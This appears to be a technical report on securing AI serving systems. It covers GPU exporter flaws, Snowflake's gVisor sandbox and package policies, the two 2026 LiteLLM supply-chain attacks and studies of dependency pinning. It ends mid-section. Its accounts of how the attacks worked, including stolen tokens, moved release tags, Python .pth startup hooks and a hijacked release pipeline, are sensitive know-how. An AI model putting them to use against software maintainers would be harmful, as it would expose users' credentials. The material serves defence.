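The GPU Operator installs DCGM Exporter, which publishes measurements such as a GPU's temperature and memory use. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that researchers at Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed the exporter to the internet without a login. About a quarter also exposed debugging pages that let an outsider exhaust the exporter's memory. The researchers first blamed the servers' operators for exposing those pages, then saw the same behaviour in NVIDIA's unmodified container. NVIDIA rated the severity of the flaw, CVE-2026-47483, at 8.2. Operators can reduce the risk by limiting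 who can reach the exporter's port.

The kernel may be the hardest item to keep up to date. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites a count by the security company Depthfirst of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. It also cites a warning that major distributions are far behind in applying fixes. The count overstates the danger to any one server, since many flaws need particular features or permissions. For example, only programs with network administration rights can exploit one flaw that an AI system found. But nobody can review thousands of flaws individually, so operators depend on how quickly their distribution releases fixes.

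That speed varies widely even for the toolkit. Version 1.19.1 was available by late May 2026, at least five weeks before NVIDIA disclosed the flaw it fixes, and its release notes did not mention security. Amazon Linux 2023 had the fix on 20 July, 19 days after NVIDIA disclosed the flaw, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). SUSE's version 15 systems got the fix for the September 2024 flaw in a 2026 update, more than a year after NVIDIA released its first patch, according to Tenable's *SUSE SLES15 / openSUSE 15 Security Update*.

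Managed services take over some of this work. Amazon's SageMaker, for example, upgrades the GPU drivers on its model servers. AWS's *Best practices to minimize interruptions during GPU driver upgrades* says customers still have to test their models, because a different driver version can change how a model interacts with the GPU. Operators who run their own machines also have to schedule the interruptions that upgrades cause. Before GPU Operator 26.7.0, an upgrade that changed only a label on the driver's pod could evict running GPU workloads from a node. The newer version restarts the driver in place if the driver's configuration hasn't changed, but updating the driver itself can still interrupt the models on that machine.

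## Snowflake's Python sandbox: from a list of permitted system calls to gVisor

Operators who write their own sandbox rules must maintain them as well as patch the host. Snowflake, a cloud data platform, restricted its customers' Python with a list of permitted system calls until the upkeep became unmanageable, then switched to gVisor. *SEE++* (Jain, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest technical account of the change, and Snowflake's *Rebuilding Snowpark's Execution Sandbox with gVisor* (2026) discusses the maintenance more directly. All the performance figures come from Snowflake itself.

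### A list of calls and a list of packages

Snowpark is the part of Snowflake that runs customers' Python, Java and Scala code. Customers use it to process data and to train and run machine-learning models without copying the data elsewhere. This code runs on the same machines as Snowflake's database query engine. In *Snowpark*, Baker, Brossard and colleagues (2025) describe the sandbox as the barrier between the code and the engine.

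In the first sandbox, a supervisor process blocked every system call that was not on an allowlist. The host's kernel still carried out the permitted calls, as it does for a container with a seccomp filter.

A separate list controlled which packages code could use. Snowflake offered a curated channel from Anaconda, a Python package distributor. Anaconda says that Snowflake selects the packages, Anaconda builds them, and Snowflake then tests and approves them. Snowflake said it chose this over allowing any package from the internet because a malicious one could corrupt or steal data. The channel now has more than 8,000 packages, according to Anaconda's *Power Reliable AI Workflows in Snowflake*.

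Customers who needed a library that wasn't in the channel had to upload it themselves. Tacoma Public Utilities, for example, used one to encrypt data for its partners. Its staff downloaded such libraries by hand, uploaded them to Snowflake and managed their versions, as a manager there explains in Snowflake's *Access PyPI Packages in Snowpark via UDFs and Stored Procedures* (2025).

Even a package in the channel might not work in a customer's function. Snowflake's *Using third-party packages* warns that some packages aren't intended for these functions because the functions run in a restricted environment.

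### Reading logs and adding calls

When the sandbox blocked a system call that a customer's program needed, Snowflake's engineers found the call in the logs and decided whether it was safe to allow. They added safe calls to the list, but Snowflake couldn't support workloads that needed unsafe ones. The engineers repeated this process each time another package failed.

The list of permitted system calls worked while customers ran a fairly narrow range of programs. As they brought more data-engineering and machine-learning packages, programs failed in more varied ways and it became harder to decide which calls to allow. Popular packages often made calls that had a legitimate use but that attackers could also use to exploit known kernel flaws. Hiring more reviewers might have shortened the wait for a decision, but it wouldn't have helped customers whose programs needed a call that was too dangerous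 to allow.

Jain and colleagues also call the process error-prone. Customers complain when the list is too strict, but probably nobody notices when it is too permissive, so reviewers are more likely to permit too many system calls than too few.

gVisor's developers point out two weaknesses in sandboxes that use ptrace, a Linux debugging feature, to inspect and approve system calls. A permitted call may itself contain a flaw, and in a program with several threads, one thread can change a call's arguments after the sandbox has checked them. The first weakness applies to any list of permitted calls, including Snowflake's. Whether the second did depends on how the supervisor intercepted calls, which Snowflake hasn't explained.

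Neither account reports how many calls were on the list, how often it changed or how many hours the reviews took. The accounts are good evidence of what the work involved, but another company couldn't use them to estimate its own costs.

### gVisor and a standard base image

Because gVisor handles most system calls itself, Snowflake no longer has to decide which ones a customer's program may send to the host. gVisor's developers maintain the short list of host calls that the Sentry may make, and the list doesn't have to grow whenever a customer installs a new package.

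Snowflake also now starts each sandbox from a standard base image that contains the system libraries many Python packages need. Previously, customers' code could depend on whatever was installed on the host machine. Snowflake can now change the host's software with less risk of breaking customers' programs, but it has to maintain the image.

### Crashes and slower starts

Moving existing workloads to gVisor caused frequent crashes and noticeable slowdowns. The worst problem was exceeding Linux's limit on the number of separate memory areas a process can have, which is 65,530 by default. Linux merges neighbouring areas when it can. One memory-intensive Python workload needed a few hundred areas on ordinary Linux but more than 500 times as many under gVisor, which exceeded the limit and crashed the sandbox.

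gVisor stores the sandbox's memory in a special file that is itself held in memory. Linux can merge two neighbouring areas only if they are also next to each other, in the same order, in that file. But gVisor was assigning addresses from the top down and places in the file from the bottom up. With invented numbers, the effect was roughly this:

```
                   addresses    place in file
before the fix
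    first block    900-999      0-99
    second block   800-899      100-199         two entries
after the fix
    first block    900-999      900-999
    second block   800-899      800-899         one merged entry
```

gVisor normally infers the right direction from the last address where the program needed new memory. When it had no such record, it went from the bottom up, and it sometimes lost the record while merging its own entries. Snowflake's engineers changed gVisor to match the two directions and keep the record.

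They tested the fix on a benchmark that builds a table by adding one list after another, a common way to prepare data for pandas or scikit-learn. The fix cut the number of entries 182-fold. This isn't directly comparable with the 500-fold increase, which was measured by comparing gVisor with Linux on a customer-style workload. If the fix had cut entries by the same factor in the workload that crashed, about a thousand would have remained, more than on Linux but far below the limit.

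Another bug crashed programs that used prophet, a forecasting package. A compiled library lists the size of each of its parts in the file and in memory, and Linux fills only the difference with zeros. gVisor kept writing zeros to the end of the memory page, which erased information that some libraries store there and need to run. Snowflake changed gVisor's loader to do what Linux does.

gVisor's developers aim to match Linux "bug-for-bug", according to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*. But a package can depend on details that nobody thought to copy, so more bugs like the one that affected prophet are likely. Snowflake contributed both fixes to the open-source project, so other users get them too. It kept many of its other performance improvements to itself, so a company that adopts gVisor for similar work may have to repeat some of the tuning.

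Sandboxes also started more slowly, especially when a busy machine had to start many at once. Snowflake's engineers traced the delay to gVisor, the programs that run customers' functions, and the time Python takes to import modules. They moved some of the setup to before the server splits into worker processes, which cut system calls by about 43% on standard machines. They also limited the number of processor cores available inside the sandbox, because background tasks were using too much processor time. Snowflake hasn't published start times from before or after these changes. Installing Anaconda packages on newly started machines can add about 30 seconds, a delay unrelated to gVisor.

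On TPCx-BB, a standard benchmark for large-scale data processing, the new sandbox was 1.5% faster overall than the old one. Jain and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs, so it is safer to conclude that the move to gVisor didn't slow Snowpark overall on this benchmark than that it made Snowpark faster. The comparison also doesn't show how much overhead gVisor adds compared with running without a sandbox, because the old sandbox added overhead too.

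gVisor needs security patches as well. In March 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025) recorded a flaw with a severity of 7.8 in runsc, the program that runs gVisor's sandboxes, which let unprivileged users reach restricted files. Snowflake has exchanged one kind of maintenance for another, but the exchange still looks worthwhile. A patch or a compatibility fix in gVisor helps every customer whose program runs into the same problem, whereas the old list could need another security decision for each new package.

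### Any package from PyPI

In April 2025, Snowflake gave customers direct access to PyPI, the public Python Package Index, which had more than 600,000 packages. The company credits gVisor with making this possible, because its engineers no longer had to adjust the sandbox to each package's system calls. gVisor also let Snowflake run customers' Python in Serverless Tasks, a service in which customers share machines that Snowflake manages. The 2026 account says the old sandbox wasn't strong enough for that. Jain and colleagues call the old sandbox sufficient for security, but presumably they mean for its uses at the time.

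Snowflake accepts only wheels, which are ready-built package files, so installing a package doesn't run a build script.

Access has become easier since then. In June 2025, an administrator had to grant it. Snowflake's documentation now says every user has it by default, though an administrator can take it away. In 2026, PyPI also became the default source in many cases, as Snowflake's *Default package source changes for Snowpark Python* explains. The change began rolling out on 26 June:

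| Account | Python version | Default source after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | 3.13 or lower | Anaconda |
| Existing | 3.14 or higher | PyPI |
| New | Any | PyPI |

An administrator can keep Anaconda with one command, because an explicit setting overrides these defaults. Without that setting, a developer in an existing account who moves a function to Python 3.14 may also switch its package source from the curated channel to PyPI, perhaps unintentionally.

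Snowflake doesn't check the security of packages from PyPI and makes customers responsible for evaluating them, though it may block a harmful package without notice. Even established packages can be unsafe, because attackers have put malware into their releases, as PyPI (2026) reported after two such attacks.

Snowflake chooses package versions when a customer creates a function and keeps using those versions until someone recreates the function. Like pinning, this keeps out later releases, whether they are malicious or fix a security flaw.

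### One package, thirty entries

Customers who want a narrower choice can set a package policy, which applies to a whole account. Snowflake's *Packages policies* describes an allowlist and a blocklist, and the blocklist takes precedence. The default allowlist contains only an asterisk, which permits everything. An administrator who replaces it has to list the Python version, every package developers ask for, and every transitive dependency.

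For NumPy, the documentation gives a list of 30 entries. They include NumPy and Python themselves, Intel's mathematics library, the encryption library OpenSSL and the database SQLite. NumPy had no dependencies at all in MLflow's example, but Anaconda treats many compiled libraries as separate packages. A shortened policy might begin like this:

```sql
CREATE PACKAGES POLICY approved_packages
  LANGUAGE PYTHON
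  ALLOWLIST = ('python==3.12.*', 'numpy', 'numpy-base',
               'mkl', 'openssl', 'sqlite', ...)
  BLOCKLIST = ('numpy==1.2.3');
```

If the administrator leaves out OpenSSL, Snowflake can't build the environment, and the command that creates the function fails. Snowflake checks the policy again whenever the function runs, so removing an entry can stop a function that previously worked. To phase out a package gradually, an administrator can put it on an additional blocklist that applies when someone creates a function. Existing functions keep running, except temporary ones.

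Snowflake provides commands that list a package's dependencies. One of the documented methods involves creating a test function, and the administrator must switch the policy off first or it may block some of the packages. Version ranges are also awkward because each list accepts only one limit per package, so the lower limit has to go in the allowlist and the upper limit in the blocklist. The documentation's example is supposed to permit versions above 1.0 and below 1.5, but it blocks only versions above 1.5, so it would also permit version 1.5.

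Maintaining a strict policy is much like maintaining Snowflake's old list of system calls, except that the customer's administrator now does the work. When a function fails, the administrator finds the missing entry, decides whether to trust it and, if so, adds it. Copying the whole dependency list into the policy is quick, but it approves 30 packages that nobody has reviewed.

The policy doesn't apply to Snowflake's built-in functions or to native apps, which are applications that run inside a customer's account.

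### The customer's own repository

Some companies already approve and scan packages in their own repositories. In August 2026, Snowflake (2026) announced a public preview that lets Python functions install packages from such a repository. Snowflake's package policy doesn't cover these packages, so each customer has to enforce its rules in its own repository, which also needs security patches.

| Source | Who vets the packages | Does Snowflake's package policy apply? |
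|---|---|---|
| Anaconda channel | Snowflake and Anaconda | Yes |
| PyPI | The customer | Yes |
| Customer's own repository | The customer, with its own tools | No |

Connecting a repository requires another allowlist, this one of web addresses. A repository may list its packages on one server and redirect downloads to another, and Snowflake blocks any server that isn't on the list. Snowflake's *Integrate customer-hosted Python artifact repositories* notes that vendors often don't document these download servers. It recommends running a test installation and recording every server it contacts. An administrator can also use a wildcard, such as one that covers all of Microsoft's Azure Blob storage addresses. This reduces maintenance, but it also permits downloads from other Azure customers' storage if the repository redirects there.

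Snowflake can keep copies of the exact files that a function uses and requires a SHA-256 hash for each one. The function then keeps working if the repository goes offline or removes a version, even if that version was removed because it was malicious. To find affected functions, an administrator can search the account for every function that depends on the package, directly or indirectly, but the account-wide records can be up to two hours out of date.

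### Data that the code is allowed to read

Suppose a company uses a Python function to predict which customers will leave, and one of the function's packages contains malicious code. gVisor makes it hard for the package to take over the machine or reach another company's data. But the package runs in the same process as the prediction code, so it can read every customer record the function receives. gVisor's developers don't consider it a flaw in gVisor if sandboxed code uses access the operator has granted, such as access to a shared folder.

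To steal the records, the package also needs a way to send them out. Snowflake's functions have no general internet access, so libraries fail if they try to download models or data while running. However, customers can open connections to chosen servers. *SNAS* (Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, separate from gVisor, that Snowflake built to manage those connections.

For each job, Snowflake turns the customer's list of permitted servers into a signed list of network addresses and ports. The machine that runs the sandbox checks every outgoing packet against this list, which takes less than 50 microseconds at the 99th percentile. A separate proxy repeats the check in case an attacker has taken over the machine. After two years and millions of jobs a day, Sharma and colleagues had seen no forbidden traffic get past both checks, though some could have gone undetected.

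The system can't inspect the data sent over a permitted connection because Snowflake chose to preserve the encryption between the function and the service it contacts. If the prediction function may contact a cloud storage service, a malicious package could use the same connection to send customer records to an attacker's account there. Customers can reduce the risk by allowing connections to fewer servers, but it remains for any function that needs a large shared service.

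Network rules can't stop a malicious package from changing the predictions, because the function returns its results to the database in the normal way. Snowflake cited both data theft and data corruption as reasons for its curated channel, and gVisor prevents neither when the code has legitimate access to the data. Customers therefore still have good reason to use the Anaconda channel or their own reviewed repository for functions that handle sensitive records, even though the sandbox can now run almost anything on PyPI.

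## LiteLLM in 2026: an approved package that turned malicious twice

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets applications use many AI models through one interface. Attackers published malicious releases of it on 24 March and 21 October 2026. Both times the malware appeared under LiteLLM's real name on PyPI, so an allowlist that approved the package by name would have let it in. In March the attackers used a stolen publishing token. In October they took over the project's release pipeline, which built, signed and published the malware as an official release.

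### Why LiteLLM holds valuable keys

AI providers have different interfaces, and LiteLLM translates between them. Developers can use it as a library inside a program or run it as a proxy (also called a gateway), a server that sits between a company's applications and the models. Suppose a company serves one model itself with vLLM and buys access to others from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its applications send every request to the proxy in the same format. The proxy chooses the right service, adds the company's key for that service and forwards the request.

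The applications then don't need the providers' keys, which is safer than copying the keys into every program, but the proxy needs all of them. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a personal account of the March attack, argues that this is why the attackers chose LiteLLM. A thief with these keys can run expensive models at the company's expense. After the October attack, it took only about four and a half hours for the attackers to start testing which AI models they could use with stolen Amazon credentials, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026).

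The security company Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

### March: a stolen publishing token

The March attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. In late February someone stole a token from Trivy's build system. Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, started replacing its credentials, but the attackers may have seen some of the new ones, according to Trend Micro. On 19 March a group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to tamper with trivy-action, the code that projects use to run Trivy on GitHub. Each release of trivy-action has a tag, a version label that anyone who controls the repository can move to different code. The group moved 76 of the 77 release tags to malicious code.

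LiteLLM ran Trivy during its builds without pinning a version, according to HackerNoon. The compromised scanner found LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token in the build environment and sent it to the attackers. Pinning a tag might not have helped, because TeamPCP had moved nearly all the tags. Pinning the hash of one commit (a saved state of the code) would have been safer, as would keeping the publishing token out of the scanner's environment.

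The attackers used the token to upload version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They didn't need to change LiteLLM's source code on GitHub. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide on Mozilla.ai's blog, points out that anyone who reviewed the code there would have found nothing wrong.

LiteLLM's official Docker images weren't affected because they pinned their dependencies and didn't use the malicious PyPI packages, according to LiteLLM's own report, *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026). A company that installed LiteLLM from PyPI that morning without a pin could get the malware.

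A mistake by the attackers helped expose them. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the malware in 1.82.8 started a new Python process, which started the malware again, and so on until one user's computer ran out of memory. The user, McMahon, traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the findings on the website of the company FutureSearch.

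Sources disagree about how long the releases were online. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, and HackerNoon gives about 45. But Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the discovery at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload, and FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the package to PyPI. PyPI is unlikely to have quarantined the package before anyone reported it, so if the discovery time is right, the releases were probably online for more than an hour.

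Estimates of the damage also differ. In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed an archive of 433,909 stolen files and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, another security company, estimated that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. The figures for organisations agree, but the number of pipelines is suspiciously close to the number of files, and only 118,829 of those files came from build machines. About 2,500 organisations is the better estimate. It counts organisations whose secrets may have leaked, and attackers may have broken into far fewer.

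### Code that runs whenever Python starts

Version 1.82.7 ran its malware when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy code. Version 1.82.8 and October's 1.107.0 could run theirs even if no program imported LiteLLM, because they used files that Python processes before it runs any program. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) calls these files startup hooks.

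Python keeps installed packages in a folder called site-packages. When it starts, it looks there for files whose names end in .pth. These normally list extra folders where Python should look for modules, but Python also executes any line that begins with an import statement. It then tries to import a module called sitecustomize, which administrators can use for settings that should apply to every program. Both features have legitimate uses, and any package can install such files. The order is roughly this:

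```
start Python
├── read the .pth files          startup code can run here
├── import sitecustomize         and here
└── run the application
    ├── set up import checks     too late to stop startup code
    └── import litellm           may never happen
```

Import checks that the application sets up therefore start too late. PyTorch's restricted loader, which checks only model files, doesn't help either.

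Startup code also means that an installed package can be dangerous even if no program imports it. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious release of mistralai, the Python package of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM told its users that they were safe because LiteLLM neither installs nor imports mistralai, and because that malware ran only on import. If the malware had been startup code, users would have been safe only if mistralai was not installed. A server that had LiteLLM only as a transitive dependency would have run the October malware as soon as Python started.

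Using pip to check for infection could start the malware again, because pip is a Python program. In October, LiteLLM advised users to delete the malicious files from the command line before running pip, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*.

Operators can start Python with the `-S` option, which skips these files, but Python then can't find installed packages unless someone adds their folder by hand. On most servers it would be easier to list the startup files in each new image and investigate any that weren't there before. A sandbox outside Python still works, because its limits already apply when the startup code runs.

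### October: malware from the official pipeline

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gave LiteLLM's corrected account of the October attack two days after the company's first one. LiteLLM had initially thought that the attacker found GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal server, and several news reports repeated this.

On 27 May someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to a deployment of LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental system whose AI agents proposed code changes on GitHub. The team quickly noticed, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the platform.

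The platform needed a GitHub token to submit its changes. LiteLLM had given it the organisation owner's token instead of creating a separate account with few rights. With that token, the attacker could change every repository. GitHub issues such tokens after a two-factor login and doesn't ask for a second login before sensitive actions.

The attacker then added build jobs that collected secrets and got tokens from two more engineers. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, dates these jobs to 11 days before the malicious release, so anyone watching for unexpected build jobs would have had time to catch the attacker.

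LiteLLM publishes from a separate repository with strict rules about who can approve changes. The attacker first proposed a change that would make this repository fetch LiteLLM's source code from somewhere else, but couldn't get it approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and push the change. After that, the publishing pipeline took its code from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm.

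A release normally also needed approval from a special account that worked only on one device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers release bug fixes, so that fixes could go out more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule, so keeping it might only have made the attack easier to notice.

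PyPI offered LiteLLM 1.107.0 from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. Security companies spotted the malware within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but LiteLLM learned of it only shortly before 13:00. This time LiteLLM's Docker images also contained the malware, because the same pipeline had built them. The images stayed online until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Anyone who downloaded the image tagged "latest" during that time got the malware without choosing a new version.

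Wiz cites about 49,000 downloads of the bad release from PyPI, according to The Vanguard USA, which also cites a report that the attack hit tens of thousands of users. If the user figure comes from the download count, it probably overstates the harm, because one company's build system can download a package many times and mirrors download it automatically. LiteLLM gets 23 million downloads a week, so it would normally get about 230,000 in the time the bad release was online. Most downloads in that period were therefore probably of older versions, perhaps partly because users had pinned them.

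### Why the repairs after March weren't enough

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated build environments. It also hired Veria Labs to audit its proxy and started paying outside researchers to report flaws. According to IT-Administrator, the new process used a private repository, signed Docker images and version tags that nobody could move, and it tied the approval account to an office laptop.

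LiteLLM also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature. Maintainers register the build workflow that may publish a project's releases, and PyPI gives that workflow a short-lived credential. This leaves no permanent publishing token for a compromised scanner to steal. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommended the feature after the March attack and said it eliminated that route entirely. That claim is fair for the March attack, in which the attackers uploaded files from outside the pipeline. In October the malicious files came from the approved workflow, so PyPI accepted them.

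The new process still depended on the security of LiteLLM's GitHub accounts. Anyone holding one particular token could switch off the process's restrictions, and LiteLLM had put that token in an experimental tool outside the release process. The safest repair would have been to give the tool a token that could only propose changes to a few repositories. Revoking the master key in May would also have stopped this attack, with much less work than building a new pipeline.

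After October, LiteLLM removed every account except one it trusted from its GitHub organisation and began replacing all its tokens. Trail of Bits later helped to harden the software. LiteLLM also opened a private registry, which will give organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before the public gets them. LiteLLM says this is because attackers can use AI agents to turn a published fix into an attack before users upgrade.

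### What a signature proves

A signature on a release shows that the file was produced by the holder of a particular key or by a particular build workflow. Provenance records where the file came from, such as the repository and workflow that produced it, but neither a signature nor provenance shows that the code is safe.

LiteLLM's pipeline signed the October release, so a signature check would have passed. However, Help Net Security reported that the Docker image's build records named Berri-AI/litellm as the source. An operator whose system required the real repository's exact name could have rejected the image, though a person reading the records might easily have missed the extra hyphen.

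Since 15 November, LiteLLM has used keyless signing, in which the build workflow proves its identity to get a short-lived certificate. This leaves no stored signing key to steal, but someone who controls the workflow can still sign malware. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the command for checking an image released on 4 December. It checks that the signature came from the official release workflow. In October the attacker changed that workflow and ran it, so a similar attack could pass this check today.

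Checking the source repository as well would be better, but it wouldn't be enough to stop someone with an owner's token. That person could put malicious code in the real repository, and every record of the code's origin would still be correct.

### What each control would have done

Suppose a company runs its own LiteLLM proxy and rebuilds it from PyPI while a malicious release is online. It approved LiteLLM months ago and set any version pins before the attack. The first five controls in this table determine whether the malicious release gets installed, and the last two limit the harm if it does.

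| Control | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by name | Installs the malware | Installs the malware |
| Version pin | Keeps the old version | Keeps the old version |
| Hash pin | Keeps the old file | Keeps the old file |
| Proof of origin | Blocks it, but only works if genuine releases have such proof | Installs it, unless the check covers the source repository |
| Seven-day cooldown | Blocks it | Blocks it |
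| Blocked egress | Malware runs but can't send secrets out | The same, and it can't fetch more code |
| No secrets in the environment | Malware runs but finds little to steal | The same, but a working proxy needs keys |

If the company had required proof of origin in March, it would probably have had to reject genuine LiteLLM releases as well as malicious ones, because LiteLLM had been publishing with a stored token and planned its move to Trusted Publishers only after the attack.

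A pin protects only until someone updates it. If an automatic update tool had proposed version 1.107.0 at noon on 21 October, it would have pinned the malware's hash. A cooldown on new releases guards against this, since both malicious releases disappeared from PyPI within hours. One product from the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security holds new packages for three days, and the company says the October attack harmed none of the product's users, according to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026). The company is advertising its own product, but the claim is plausible because the release was gone in under two hours.

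In October, security companies found the malware within minutes by examining new releases. Cooldowns therefore don't always depend on somebody else installing the malware first, which is a common objection to them. The more serious drawback is that pins and cooldowns also delay security fixes, and researchers have tried to measure the resulting harm.

Blocking egress works best when only a short list of exact addresses is allowed. The March malware sent secrets to models.litellm.cloud and the October malware sent them to litellm.dev. Both look like addresses that LiteLLM might use, so an administrator who approved them from a log of failed connections could have let the secrets out. The October malware also read a file on GitHub every hour to get the address from which to fetch more code. A company that permits GitHub would have let it read the file, but could still have blocked the server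 at that address.

Rules for internet traffic don't stop damage inside the company's network. The March malware also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters by starting privileged pods on every node, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. To prevent that, the operator has to deny the proxy permission to create pods.

Removing secrets is practical on machines that only build or test software. It wouldn't have protected this company's proxy, because an image built there would still have carried the startup files to a server with all the keys. The October malware could also read providers' keys from the proxy's database. Operators can still reduce the loss by giving the proxy separate keys with low spending limits and by keeping unrelated cloud credentials off the server.

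### New files in old releases

A version pin without a hash has another weakness. PyPI used to let projects add files to a version long after its release, so someone with a stolen publishing token could add a malicious file to a version that companies had already approved. An installer might then choose that file because it suited the machine better than the older files. A cooldown that checked only the version's age could also miss it.

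In July 2026 PyPI restricted adding files to old releases, which makes it harder for attackers to add malicious ones. The rule wouldn't have stopped either attack on LiteLLM, because both used new version numbers. Hash pins protect against files added to old releases even without the rule.

Other AI packages were also attacked in 2026. The May attack on mistralai was part of a campaign that also hit more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. In November, attackers hijacked the package for Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. A company that approved all packages from large publishers such as Microsoft would have approved that one.

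## Pin, update or wait: what studies of dependency policy found

Pinning a server's packages to approved versions keeps out malicious new releases, but it also keeps out security fixes. Installing every update immediately lets in both. A compromise is a cooldown, which requires a new release to reach a set age before anyone installs it. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence on this choice, though none measured how many real attacks a policy stopped.

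### Known flaws in 52 language models

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the GitHub repositories of 52 open-source language models. The code imported 482 different packages, 94 of which come with Python. A database run by the security company Snyk listed 890 flaws in these packages.

Only 33 of the repositories had a file that listed package versions. In 25 of these (75.8%), the file allowed at least one version with a known flaw. The paper's abstract applies that percentage to all the models, but the other 19 had no file to check.

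Exact pins were less likely than version ranges to include a flaw (19.8% against 28.5%). This doesn't show that pinning is safer, because the team counted a range as vulnerable if any version in it had a flaw, even if an installer would normally pick a newer, fixed one. Pins can also preserve flaws. For example, the model StarCoder's pinned versions of Transformers and tqdm, a progress-bar package, both had known flaws. Of the 22 version rules for Transformers in the sample, 18 allowed a flawed version.

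Half of the flaws had existed for more than 56.2 months before disclosure, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. But 68.9% already had a fix when they were disclosed, so operators who updated routinely, rather than only in response to alerts, would often have had the fix before hearing of the flaw. For another 28%, the fix came after disclosure, with a median delay of 25 days. No update policy helps during that delay, so operators have to rely on the sandbox or turn off the affected feature.

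TensorFlow, Django and Ansible accounted for 71% of all flaws, so the overall figures reflect those three packages more than a typical dependency. A package may also have a high count partly because researchers have examined it closely.

Only nine of the 52 repositories had accepted any change related to a vulnerability. The team found 100 such changes, 79 of which updated a package. Half of the updates came within 11 days of the fixed version's release, and the slowest took 502 days. The 11-day figure overstates how quickly maintainers responded because it excludes updates that never happened.

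Liu and colleagues didn't check whether the models' code ever used the flawed parts of the packages. Some of the repositories probably hold research code that nobody runs in production. The study is therefore good evidence that people neglect these lists, but weaker evidence that attackers could break into the servers.

### Pinning in a simulation

*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) also considers neglect, simulating what happens when a project pins its packages and then does nothing for a year. The study uses npm because earlier research discusses it more than any other package system. Most npm dependencies "float", meaning the installer may choose any new release within a range.

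The sample had 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other GitHub projects that use npm. For each one, the team took the list of dependencies as of September 2022 and made a second copy in which every direct dependency was pinned. An undocumented npm option let them install both copies as if on five dates over the following year. Averaged over all five dates, the results were:

| Average per project | Original list | Direct dependencies pinned |
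|---|---|---|
| Floating dependencies | 432.4 | 427.8 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Dependencies with known flaws | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| Packages present in several versions | 22.4 | 23.5 |

A malicious release could get in through any floating dependency without anyone's approval. Pinning barely reduced the number of floating dependencies because a project's own pins cover only its direct dependencies, and the median GitHub project had 11 of those and 150 transitive ones.

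The effect of pinning also depends on how many dependencies a project has. In the team's statistical model, pinning changes the logarithm of the number of floating dependencies by about −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(n), where n is the total number of dependencies. That is roughly 28% fewer floating dependencies for a project with 10 dependencies and 12% fewer for one with 100, but 13% more for one with 2,000. The team puts the switch from fewer to more at 498 dependencies, and 26% of the GitHub projects had at least that many.

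Pinning can increase the number because npm may install several versions of the same package. In this invented example, an application uses a package called parser directly and also through another package called report:

```
parser floats
├── the application accepts 1.0 or later
├── report accepts 1.2 or later
└── npm installs parser 1.5 for both

parser pinned to 1.0
├── the application gets parser 1.0
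└── report gets parser 1.5
```

With the pin, the project has two copies of parser. Each copy brings its own dependencies, most of them unpinned, so an attacker has more packages or version ranges to target.

Python's installers have to find one version of each package that suits everything in the environment. Here no such version would exist, so the installation would fail. For this reason, He and colleagues expect that pinning direct dependencies in such a system would still do little to keep out malicious releases, but wouldn't make things worse. Conflicts between packages would take up more time than in npm. The study covers only npm, so these predictions are reasoned rather than measured, and its threshold of 498 shouldn't be applied to a Python server.

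One finding does apply to model code. Pinning only direct dependencies leaves transitive ones free to change, as in MLflow's short requirements file. The paper's title is broader than its result, since He and colleagues recommend that applications use a lock file, which also pins transitive dependencies. About 44% of the GitHub projects in the sample had one. A model server is an application, so its operator can use a lock file too. The drawback is that someone then has to decide when to update packages they may never have heard of.

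### Who uses cooldowns

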